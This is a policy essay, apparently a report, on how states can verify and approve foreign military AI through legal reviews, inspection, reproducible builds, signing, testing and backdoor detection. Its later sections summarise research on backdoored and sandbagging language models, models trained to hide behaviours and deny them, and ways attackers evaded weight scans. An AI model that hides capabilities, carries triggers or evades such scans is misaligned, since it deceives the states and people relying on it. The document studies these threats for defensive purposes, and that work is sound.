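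The November 2024 text still appears to be in force, although the ministry had promised to review it within two years. It is likely to change. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff, ministry leaders promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI and said they want to explore ways to quickly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". That same month, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. If they do, the tests will matter much more, because no person will be there to catch a bad choice.

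The main American rules are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update.

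The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the update should apply this definition to the software that directs a strike as well as to the drone that carries it out. That would close a gap, but software that proposes targets to a human would still not count as an autonomous weapon.

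Under Trump's memorandum, agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. An ally buying American AI might want the same protection. But a company can't promise that its own government will leave the system alone, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed a week after the memorandum.

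US officials are trying to avoid repeating approvals within their own government. A September 2026 memo on defences against drones bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. They must also use clearances from other services and federal agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. This makes sense inside one government, because its agencies work under the same law and can share their files. A foreign buyer that did the same would be relying on files it may never have seen.

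### What ends an approval

An approval covers one version of a system, used for a stated purpose in stated conditions. Lawyers disagree about how much a system has to change before a state must conduct a new legal review. Buchan argues that only a "material" change requires a new review. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not be material, but letting defensive software attack the enemy's networks would be. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives, and Britain said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to a further review.

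Buchan's test is sensible for hardware. With AI, it is hard to know whether a change is material without testing the result, because retraining can have side effects. A workable compromise would be to retest after every change to the model, and to repeat the legal review if its performance or use has changed materially.

A model can lose old skills when it learns new ones, so each new version needs tests of both. The UK Ministry of Defence requires these tests. If a supplier hosts the model on its own servers, the supplier could replace it without notice, leaving the ministry with a valid approval for a model it no longer uses. At the least, the ministry's contract should guarantee advance notice of a replacement and time to test it.

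Fine-tuning on local data raises the same problem, but more often. In a war, a force might want to retrain its recogniser every week. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by West Point's Lieber Institute, suggests that US Army lawyers at headquarters could review the base system and leave later modifications to legal staff in the theatre. It also urges the Army to define when retraining on new enemy tactics becomes a "substantial modification". Reviewing modifications in the theatre would save time, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their lawyers in the field will always have the technical knowledge to review AI.

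Connecting a model to new sensors or weapons can invalidate old test results even if the model stays the same. A different camera, for instance, may produce blurrier pictures. The British directive therefore requires teams to analyse the differences whenever they move AI to a system with different hardware or inputs. Some buyers also need the seller's permission to make such changes. Gupta reports that France withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer of India's Rafale fighters, so India needs French authorisation to add its own weapons.

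A system can lose its approval when it is used in a new theatre or for a new purpose, even if the equipment stays the same. These changes are the easiest to miss because they require no engineering work. For example, an officer may start using a surveillance map to plan strikes. The British directive requires officials to re-examine who controls the system and who is responsible for it whenever the context of its use changes.

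### From sorting pictures to nominating targets

The invented state of Belmar, which bought a recognition model from the company Orrin in neighbouring Arvia, could face nearly all of these changes at once. Suppose Belmar first uses a sealed copy on a peacekeeping mission in a desert country. The model sorts drone pictures overnight, and in the morning analysts check everything it flagged. Belmar's weapons directorate approved this use after reading Orrin's test report and trying the model on 10,000 desert pictures. Two years later, a third country invades northern Belmar, and the army wants the model to nominate targets for its artillery.

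The move from the desert to Belmar's own countryside already undermines the trial results. Let p be the share of pictures that contain a military vehicle, d the share of those that the model flags, and f the share of other pictures that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the model flags 90 per cent of pictures that contain a military vehicle (d) and 2 per cent of those that don't (f). In the desert, one picture in ten contained a military vehicle, so 10,000 pictures produced 900 correct flags and 180 false ones, and 83 per cent of the flags were right. Belmar's roads are full of civilian traffic, and only one picture in a thousand contains a military vehicle. There, the same model produces nine correct flags and about 200 false ones from 10,000 pictures, so only 4 per cent of the flags are right.

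That calculation assumes that the model recognises vehicles as well in snowy woods as in sand, which it probably won't. Belmar can measure the new error rates itself by filming its own countryside. Orrin knows which landscapes and vehicles were in the training footage, so it knows where the model is most likely to fail.

Belmar can't open the sealed copy, so it then asks Orrin to retrain the model on 5,000 local pictures. Orrin's test report and the desert trial both covered the model before this retraining. Belmar can repeat its own trial, but only Orrin has the original test pictures needed to check whether the model has lost any of its earlier abilities. If those pictures came from Arvian military drones, Orrin may need Arvia's permission to share them.

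When the army connects the model to its guns, it also needs new evidence. The analysts only had to know that a picture contained a tank, but the gunners have to know where the tank is to within a few metres. Neither Orrin nor the directorate has tested for that accuracy. The company that built the drone's camera and navigation system has some of the information needed, and the maker of the artillery software has some too. These companies may never have spoken to Orrin.

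The new purpose clearly brings the model under Article 36 and makes its errors much more serious. A false alarm in the desert wasted a minute of an analyst's time, but in Belmar it could kill a family in a van. Even a correct label may not be enough, because a truck could be carrying shells or refugees. Orrin built the model to recognise vehicles, so nobody has evidence that it can distinguish between them. Belmar would have to find out what the truck was carrying from another source before each strike.

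The old approval also depended on analysts who had all morning to find mistakes, while an artillery officer under fire may have one minute. Only Belmar can measure how many errors its officers catch at that speed, by adding known false targets to an exercise. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review, because the problem lies more in how forces use them, including the speed and volume of their suggestions. Belmar's directorate should therefore limit how many targets the model may nominate to each officer per hour, as well as set an acceptable error rate.

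Inspectors can still rely on some of the old evidence. If they found no outside connection in the conventional code, and nobody has changed that code, they don't have to inspect it again. The directorate could also approve the model in stages, beginning with use on open farmland in daylight and requiring a second source to confirm every target. With an invasion under way, that is probably more realistic than asking the army to wait for a complete set of tests.

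### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose the model nominates a bus full of evacuees as a target and Belmar's artillery hits it. Investigators find that Orrin's retraining made the model more likely to mistake long vehicles for missile launchers. Orrin had left some pictures of buses out of the training set because they came from a sensor that Arvia considered secret. The officer who approved the strike had 40 seconds to look at the picture of the target.

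Belmar is responsible under international law for what its armed forces did. This is right, because otherwise a state could escape responsibility by buying its weapons abroad. But Belmar lacked the information that would have prevented the mistake. Orrin knew about the missing pictures, but not that the model would choose targets on roads full of buses. Arvia knew why the pictures were missing and had no part in the attack. If Arvia keeps the training records secret, Belmar may not even be able to find out what went wrong.

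The British directive requires named people to take responsibility at every stage, including for the correctness of training data. A ministry cannot appoint or discipline a foreign company's engineers as it can its own staff. The official who accepts the risk may be vouching for facts that only the supplier knows. Gupta points out that buying from several suppliers makes it even less clear who is accountable.

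Responsibility is hard to trace even when one state controls the whole system. Cole and Wilkinson describe an American strike on a school during the war with Iran. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and human reviewers missed the error. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a potential war crime. If a foreign company had supplied the algorithm, investigators would also have needed evidence from another country.

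It is also unclear what to expect of the officer who approves a strike. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, notes that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for commanders who act on an AI recommendation. Without one, a court could either blame or excuse the officer for trusting a model that the ministry had approved.

### Must a state be able to examine what it fields?

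One position is that no state should field a system it can't examine. Buchan gives this some support when he warns that if nobody can explain how a model distinguishes soldiers from civilians, it may do so in every test through "more luck than judgement". Tests can also miss a backdoor. On this view, a buyer that relies on the seller's word has not made the determination that Article 36 requires.

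Applied strictly, that standard would keep most states from using advanced military AI. Few have specialists who could study a large model's weights, even if the supplier shared them. A small country facing invasion would have to fight with older weapons, which might be less accurate and kill more civilians. The standard would also stop countries from using many systems they built themselves, since developers often can't explain their models' decisions.

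The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that some individual AI decisions may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. It also allows teams to argue that an AI system is acceptable if it is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. That is a fair starting point, because nobody can directly inspect how an officer makes decisions either. But a thousand drones running the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas officers make different mistakes at different times. The ministry expects some uses of AI to carry too much risk, and its directive forbids them.

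The two sides are partly worried about different failures: ordinary errors and sabotage. Testing measures ordinary errors well if the test pictures resemble those the system will process in use, but neither testing nor reading the weights can reliably rule out sabotage. A more useful minimum would be for the state to hold a fixed copy of the system, know enough about its training to choose difficult tests, and be able to run them without the supplier present.

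Many small states could meet that standard with a sealed copy of a recogniser, their own footage and a few competent testers, but not with a hosted model that the supplier can replace at any time. A ministry might still use such a model to sort pictures, but should not let it nominate targets, even if it did well in a recent test.

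## Can inspection show that a system is what its supplier says?

In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where British specialists could read the source code of the equipment it sold to British phone networks. Ten years later the specialists knew the equipment's faults well, but they were still trying to prove that the code they read was the code the networks ran. A ministry that inspects a foreign AI system can face the same problem. It also cannot learn how a model will behave by reading the model's weights.

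### Britain's Huawei laboratory

Huawei owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) and agreed its budget, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products it inspected. The 40 or so staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board that supervised them, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's head office was not interfering. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), British officials also had to accept that the building was secure enough for the work, and Huawei had to accept that it was secure enough to hold all the company's source code.

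In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the phone companies. Many were elementary, such as default passwords and badly handled memory. The NCSC did not believe that the faults came from interference by the Chinese state. It based this judgement on the pattern of faults. Reading the code could hardly have proved it, since a careful saboteur would plant something that looked like a mistake.

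The centre normally reported faults to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, but it could withhold details from Huawei while Britain protected itself, and it did so in 2019 (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). That year the centre also found critical flaws in fixed-line equipment. Huawei repaired them, but the repair added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences.

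The staff had more trouble connecting the code to the equipment. Engineers write source code, which a compiler translates into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. To show that Huawei's binary came from the code the staff had read, the centre had to build its own binary from that code and compare the two. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei had been sending only the code for features British companies had bought.

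Huawei promised the full code in December 2016, but its build process made it hard to check that the code matched the binaries. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier jobs, components with the same version number had different contents, and some of the tools could turn the same source into different binaries. By March 2019 the centre had matched the source to the binary for one product, in a version that no British network could install. It had matched eight builds by the end of that year, but the Oversight Board called the work a "bespoke project", not a routine result of Huawei's engineering. Huawei supplied eight matching builds in 2020 and promised to do the same for every official release it sold to British carriers from December 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

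Even a perfect match would have proved only that the binary was built from the source code. The board pointed out in 2019 that this link does not show the quality or security of either. The centre's knowledge also went out of date. In 2019 it had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four phone companies. American sanctions then forced Huawei to replace components, and in July 2020 the NCSC advised the companies to stop buying some products because it could no longer give enough assurance about them.

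The centre was useful because British network operators learned about hundreds of weaknesses that they could then fix or guard against. But it needed about 40 security-cleared specialists and a supplier willing to hand over everything, and the board still offered only "limited assurance" in 2019 and 2020. A small defence ministry is unlikely to do better with a few weeks' access to a supplier's laptop.

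### The compiler nobody inspected

Even if the ministry gets all the source code, finds nothing wrong with it and builds the program itself, the program could still contain a back door. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

*Ken Thompson's "cc hack"* summarises Thompson's two-part trick. He first altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the login program, which checks passwords, it added a back door that let him in. The login program's own source code stayed clean, but anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed the alteration. He therefore made a second alteration, which added both alterations whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the compiler's source code.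 After that, anyone who compiled the clean source with the rigged compiler got another rigged compiler.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). Someone could play the same trick in a processor's microcode, where it would be harder to find. Malware has since spread through programming tools, including Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015, according to wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016).

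Engineers can check ordinary software with a reproducible build, which produces the same binary, bit for bit, whoever runs it. They fix the versions of all the tools and remove accidental differences, such as the timestamps that some compilers write into files. Norway, Britain and the supplier can then each build the program on their own computers and compare the results. If an attacker had corrupted only the supplier's build computer, the supplier's file would not match the other two.

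If all three used the same rigged compiler, though, their files would match and all would contain the back door. A method called "diverse double-compiling" can detect this. The checkers translate the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an unrelated maker. This produces a new compiler that should do the same job as the suspect one, and they use it to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been rigged and its builds are reproducible, the final file will be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source code. To avoid detection, an attacker would have had to rig both compilers in compatible ways.

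A ministry can reasonably demand reproducible builds for the conventional parts of an AI system, such as the inference code and the software that passes a label to a gun. Together with a source review, these builds give good evidence about what those parts do. They don't help with the weights, which come from training and have no readable source to compare them with.

### Which model is running

Cold War inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons it gave off. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model's weights and code give no such outward sign of what it will do. But inspectors can use them to check a model's identity very exactly.

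A supplier signs a model by combining the checksum of its weights with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The approving authority can add its own signature to the version it has tested and have the drones set to load only versions that carry it. An update from the supplier would then not load until the authority had tested and signed it.

The signatures should cover the configuration as well as the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that attackers can also hide ordinary malware in a model file, where it runs as soon as somebody loads the file. Conventional malware scanners are the first defence against that.

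A valid signature proves only that the signer approved the file, not that the file is safe. A supplier that rigs its own product can also sign it, as Crypto AG could have done with the cipher machines it rigged.

Attestation lets a customer check which model a distant computer is running now. The manufacturer installs a private key in the computer's processor. When the machine starts, the processor calculates checksums of the software and the weights as they load. The customer sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the checksums, so the host can't replay an old answer. If the checksums match those of the approved version, the customer knows that a genuine processor has loaded it.

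This would be most useful for detecting an unannounced change to a hosted model, though it would not guarantee that the service stays on. The customer also has to trust the company that made the processor, which may be in the same country as the supplier. With hosted access, the supplier has a motive to cheat and keeps the machine in its own building, where it has ample time to attack the hardware.

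### Training the model again

A recipient with the full set of data and code could try to check a model the way a reproducible build checks a program, by repeating the training and comparing the weights. The weights would often differ even if the supplier were honest, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Training involves a huge number of these sums, spread over many processors that may finish in a different order each time, and small differences grow as training continues.

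Engineers can force a fixed order on identical hardware, at some cost in speed. They can also avoid repeating everything. The supplier saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, and the recipient picks some intervals at random, repeats the training between one copy and the next, and checks that the result is close enough. If the supplier tampered with 10 of 1,000 intervals and the recipient repeats 50, the chance of choosing at least one bad interval is roughly

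1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

Fifty intervals are a twentieth of the work. That might take an afternoon for a drone's recogniser, but it would cost about $50 million for a language model that cost a billion dollars to train. The "close enough" standard also leaves the supplier some room to make small changes.

A successful retraining check proves that the disclosed data and procedure produced the model, but if the data contain poisoned examples, retraining will reproduce the backdoor. The recipient should also have a say in the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that these can hide a backdoor in some models. Retraining is useful mainly because it ties the model to a particular dataset, which people can then examine.

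### How much a clean test proves

None of these checks measures behaviour, so the approving authority has to run the model and see what it does. Let p be the true share of inputs on which the model fails. The chance that n independent tests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

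The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a recogniser makes no mistakes in 10,000 tests, the authority can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on less than 0.03 per cent of inputs like those tested. Even so, a fleet of drones that processes a million pictures a day could make up to 300 mistakes daily. To lower that limit to one a day, the authority would need three million tests without a mistake.

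The tests must also be independent, which is easy to overlook. At 25 frames a second, 10,000 frames are less than seven minutes of video. They show much the same trucks in the same light, so they count as a handful of tests at most. An authority learns more from 500 pictures taken in different places and weather than from one long flight.

Against sabotage, the same arithmetic is almost useless. Suppose the trigger is one particular string out of 2⁶⁴ possible ones, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If testers try a million strings at random, their chance of hitting it is

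10⁶ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5 in 10¹⁴.

The model very rarely fails on random inputs, as the tests suggest, but an enemy who knows the trigger can choose inputs that contain it, and the backdoor may then work every time.

Many triggers are more ordinary, like the date in *Sleeper Agents* or the folder name in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and testers can guess some of them. They can set the clock forward a few years, put the names of their own bases and units into the prompts, or paint unusual marks on a tank before filming it. Each guess takes little effort to test, but a test that finds nothing rules out only the trigger it tried.

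Real backdoors may also be easier to set off than their makers intended. Microsoft's researchers found that parts of a trigger phrase, or garbled versions of it, often worked. In some models a single token from the phrase was enough. A language model may have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a tester with a local copy could try them all in a day. Somebody would still have to recognise the bad behaviour, though.

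### Searching the model's internals

A recipient with white-box access can search for a backdoor instead of relying on chance to find it. IARPA's programme tried two main approaches, according to Reese and colleagues. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has clean ones for comparison, but the oddities are hard to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off suspicious behaviour. It takes far more computing but was probably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

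Neither transferred easily from one kind of AI to another, so a ministry can't assume that a scanner for language models will work on a drone's recogniser. The report is pessimistic even about language models, which it describes as a "security crisis" because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

Microsoft published one of the more encouraging results in February 2026. Language models tend to memorise training text, especially poisoned examples, so its scanner gets the model to output fragments of what it has memorised. It then tries the fragments in prompts and measures whether each one draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and whether the answers become unusually predictable. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

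The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones, according to Matsuoka. On a harder task, in which the backdoor made models write insecure code in varying ways, it recovered a working trigger in most of six models but not all. These figures would be good enough to change a ministry's mind. If it had put the chance of a fixed-response backdoor at 10 per cent, a clean scan would reduce it to

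(0.1 × 5/41) / (0.1 × 5/41 + 0.9) ≈ 1.3 per cent.

But 13 clean models is a small sample, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 20 per cent, by the same reasoning as for clean tests. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that handle images. The scanner also needs the model files, so a customer with only hosted access cannot use it.

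The calculation also assumes that the attacker did not prepare for the scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much that assumption matters. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the trusted model it came from, and ranks every token by how strongly the changes in the early layers respond to it. It then corrects the ranking using a few harmless fine-tuned versions, because all fine-tuning makes some of the same changes. In one test the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested.

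Khilar then tried to evade the scan. When the backdoor training also penalised the pattern the scan looks for, the scan missed the trigger in all eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time. Another evasion, which kept the backdoor training from changing the scanned layers and disguised this, defeated the scan in all 16 cases. All the models were small, with well under a billion parameters. The method also requires a trusted original, so it would suit a ministry that had hired a contractor to fine-tune an open-weight model it already trusted, but not a ministry that had bought a foreign model trained from scratch.

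*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) avoids that requirement. Its method trains a public model, possibly from a different family, to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't include the trigger, so the imitator doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The testers then give both models a wider set of prompts and look for those on which the two models' calculations differ most. One suspect model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter, and the difference was far larger on prompts of that kind than on others.

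The method also flags subjects close to the trigger, so an investigator knows where to start. It worked on several kinds of hidden behaviour, including political censorship in a Chinese model. When the team trained a suspect model to resemble the clean one internally, the backdoor got weaker. This result is more hopeful than Khilar's, but the team tried only one natural form of evasion. The team also made sure that some of its test prompts were close to the triggers, and a ministry could not know whether its own were.

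Another option is to monitor the system in use and detect a backdoor when it is triggered, without having to find it beforehand. Matsuoka reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity could tell when test models were about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one normal case, they scored the triggered one higher more than 99 per cent of the time, although some had never seen the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, but with a known trigger. However, the features that revealed a trigger did not always control the behaviour, so misbehaviour may be easier to detect than to fix. Whoever does the monitoring needs access to the model's internals while it is in service.

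### When auditors don't know the answer

In most of these experiments, the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves and knew what success would look like. A ministry would be closer to the position of the auditors in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five language models for the game. Some hid their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the rest were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A supplier could use the same password technique to sell a model that performs worse for the customer than for the supplier's own army.

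With access to the weights and 160 hours of work between them, the auditors classified one model out of five correctly. They missed a model that was hiding its ability and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Classifiers that read the models' internals did better than questioning, but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, caused false alarms. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two out of five right, which is still worse than chance.

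Five models are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the game did produce one useful method. Training a model on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in every model that had been hiding it. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so the method is better at restoring hidden performance than at proving that a model was hiding it. That may be enough for an authority that mainly wants a working system, as long as it has the right to fine-tune the model and has correct answers for the task it cares about.

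A larger study suggests that white-box access helps less consistently than one might expect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary chat, and 58 per cent of the time with the best tool, which was not a white-box one. That tool had the model continue many pieces of raw text, outside the usual conversation format.

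Tools that read the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from about 40 to 47 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on those with the strongest training against confession. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded only 22 per cent of the time on the hardest group. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, often ignored a useful tool or followed a false lead, so a better investigator would probably get more out of the same access. Having the weights also makes it possible to use the raw-text method that worked best, which customers of many hosted services could not use because those services accept only ordinary conversations.

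Auditors do better when they know what to look for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes models that encouraged extreme acts that would benefit one politician. Questioning the models failed even when the auditors knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Once they knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded 17 per cent of the time. But when another language model read a sample of the training conversations, it picked out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than when they made up a larger share.

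A ministry that suspects its supplier might learn more from the training data than from months of querying the finished model. But it would have to repeat at least part of the training to confirm that the supplier had shown it the real data.

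## Should safety code be shared with a rival?

Military rivals have a reason to want each other's weapons to be safe, because an accident on one side could start a war that hurts both. A state might therefore consider giving a rival some of its safety code, meaning software that prevents accidents or unauthorised use, such as a routine that makes a drone turn back when it loses contact with its operator. The United States faced much the same question about nuclear weapons in the 1960s and decided to share.

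### Locks for Soviet bombs

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons assigned to NATO forces in National Security Action Memorandum 160. That December the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The administration hoped the Soviet government would copy the idea.

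*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this sharing was possible. Both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. An early lock was essentially a combination switch in the arming circuit. Soviet engineers could build one without American parts and would learn hardly anything about American warheads, and the lock would not make a Soviet bomb more powerful.

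The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to its weapons. It is hard to say how much the American hint contributed, because Moscow had its own strong reasons to keep local commanders from firing nuclear weapons.

Later American locks were harder to share. Engineers built them deep into the warhead so that a thief could not easily wire around them, and some versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. To explain why such a lock is hard to bypass, an engineer has to explain the parts around it. That could help a rival design better warheads or defeat the American locks.

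The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that complex safety technologies are harder to share than simple ones. A state can pass on a simple one in a speech. A complex one depends on engineers' unwritten know-how, so sharing it requires long contact between experts who trust each other and puts more secrets at risk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that cooperation in a future emergency may depend on whether American and Chinese specialists are already talking.

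The two countries now talk much less about nuclear security than they used to. They jointly opened a training centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but their rivalry has since "derailed official engagement", according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. NTI still brings experts from both countries together at the centre, most recently in July 2026.

### Why Pakistan distrusted American locks

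The United States spent almost $100 million after the September 2001 attacks helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, the New York Times reported in 2007. The money paid for items such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. American officials also debated whether to offer permissive action links but decided against it, partly because of legal doubts about helping a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its warheads.

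Pakistani officials reportedly feared that an American lock could contain a hidden kill switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. Pakistan said it had developed its own locks instead.

The fear of a hidden kill switch was reasonable, whether or not anyone in Washington had considered installing one. A lock must be able to stop the weapon, which makes it the ideal place to hide one. The more complex the lock, the harder it is for the recipient to rule out a kill switch.

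AI safety code from a rival could also be used for sabotage. Suppose China received an American routine that grounds a drone when it loses contact with its operator. The routine would need the power to ground the drone, so Chinese engineers would have to make sure that nothing else could trigger it. They could probably do this for a few hundred lines of ordinary code, but it would be much harder for a trained safeguard, such as a model that reads another model's orders and blocks the dangerous ones.

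The Soviet Union never had this problem, because it received an idea and built the hardware itself. The same approach would suit most AI safeguards. The owner can describe what the safeguard does, publish accounts of the accidents that led to it and supply a set of tests, and the rival can then write its own version. The rival has to do some work, but this removes most of the suspicion, and the owner doesn't have to hand over any code that its own weapons run.

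### Reagan's offer and Gorbachev's milking machines

Two decades later, President Ronald Reagan offered to share a much more advanced technology than a lock with the Soviet Union. His Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, was a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. Reagan wanted to share the result so that Soviet leaders would not fear an American attack once the United States was protected from retaliation. Walter Mondale, his opponent in the 1984 election, objected in a televised debate that the system would contain America's most advanced computers and engineering, and said he would not let the Soviet Union have that technology.

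Reagan repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the American record, Gorbachev replied that he could not take it seriously, because the United States would not even share milking machines. He said that sharing missile defences would be a "second American revolution". The summit ended without an agreement, because Reagan would not confine the research to the laboratory.

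Reagan seems to have meant the offer, but Gorbachev was right to discount it. Any working system was many years away, and Reagan would leave office in January 1989. A later president could have cancelled the promise, and Mondale's objection suggests that many American politicians would have wanted to. Sharing the shield would also have meant sharing the sensors and computers that find a missile in flight, which, unlike a combination switch, have many other military uses.

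Anyone who offers safety code to a rival today also has to deal with chip restrictions. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. A Chinese official might doubt that a government that restricts China's access to chips would give it safety software free of tampering.

### Which kinds of work are safest to share

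Bucknall and colleagues try to make this general suspicion more specific by asking what could go wrong with each kind of joint research on AI safety. Their main case is the United States and China, and they name four risks.

Joint work could advance AI for everyone, including its dangerous abilities. Safety research has advanced AI before, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. It began partly as a safety technique and also made models much more useful. Joint work could also help the rival catch up, or expose secrets that aren't about AI. For example, studying how AI might attack a country's computer networks requires knowledge of those networks. A partner could also use its access to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor.

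They then weigh these risks in four areas where governments or researchers have proposed cooperation. These are verification (tools for checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing went into training it), protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared computers and software), and evaluations (methods of testing what a model can do).

| Area | Advancing AI for everyone | Helping the rival catch up | Exposing secrets | Opening a way to do harm |
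|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if the tool only confirms a stated fact | Low if both sides already know the kind of fact it checks | Inspectors may learn about chips and site security | A partner could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Little, if they avoid details of national security | No access to systems, but a state may bend a standard in its own favour |
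| Infrastructure | Possible, because most tools have many uses | Possible, though partners can see how each other uses it | Possible where it builds on national systems | Partners could misuse the computers or tamper with the software |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Methods that bring out a model's best performance can also improve it | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias | Joint tests may require privileged access to the models |

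Verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation because the partners can work on them without improving anybody's model. A tool that confirms how many chips a data centre contains doesn't make the chips more useful. Under a protocol, the two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident and whom to tell about one without describing their own systems. They could also agree on standards for protecting model weights from theft while keeping their defences secret, as countries already do with encryption standards.

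Evaluations are harder to share safely because a technique for testing a model can also improve its performance. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers try to get its best performance. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. If American testers taught Chinese colleagues an equally effective technique for cyberattack tests, those colleagues would also learn how to get more out of a cyberweapon. But Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against all joint work on evaluations or infrastructure. Tests for false or biased answers reveal little of military value, and Britain and Singapore have published testing software that anyone can use.

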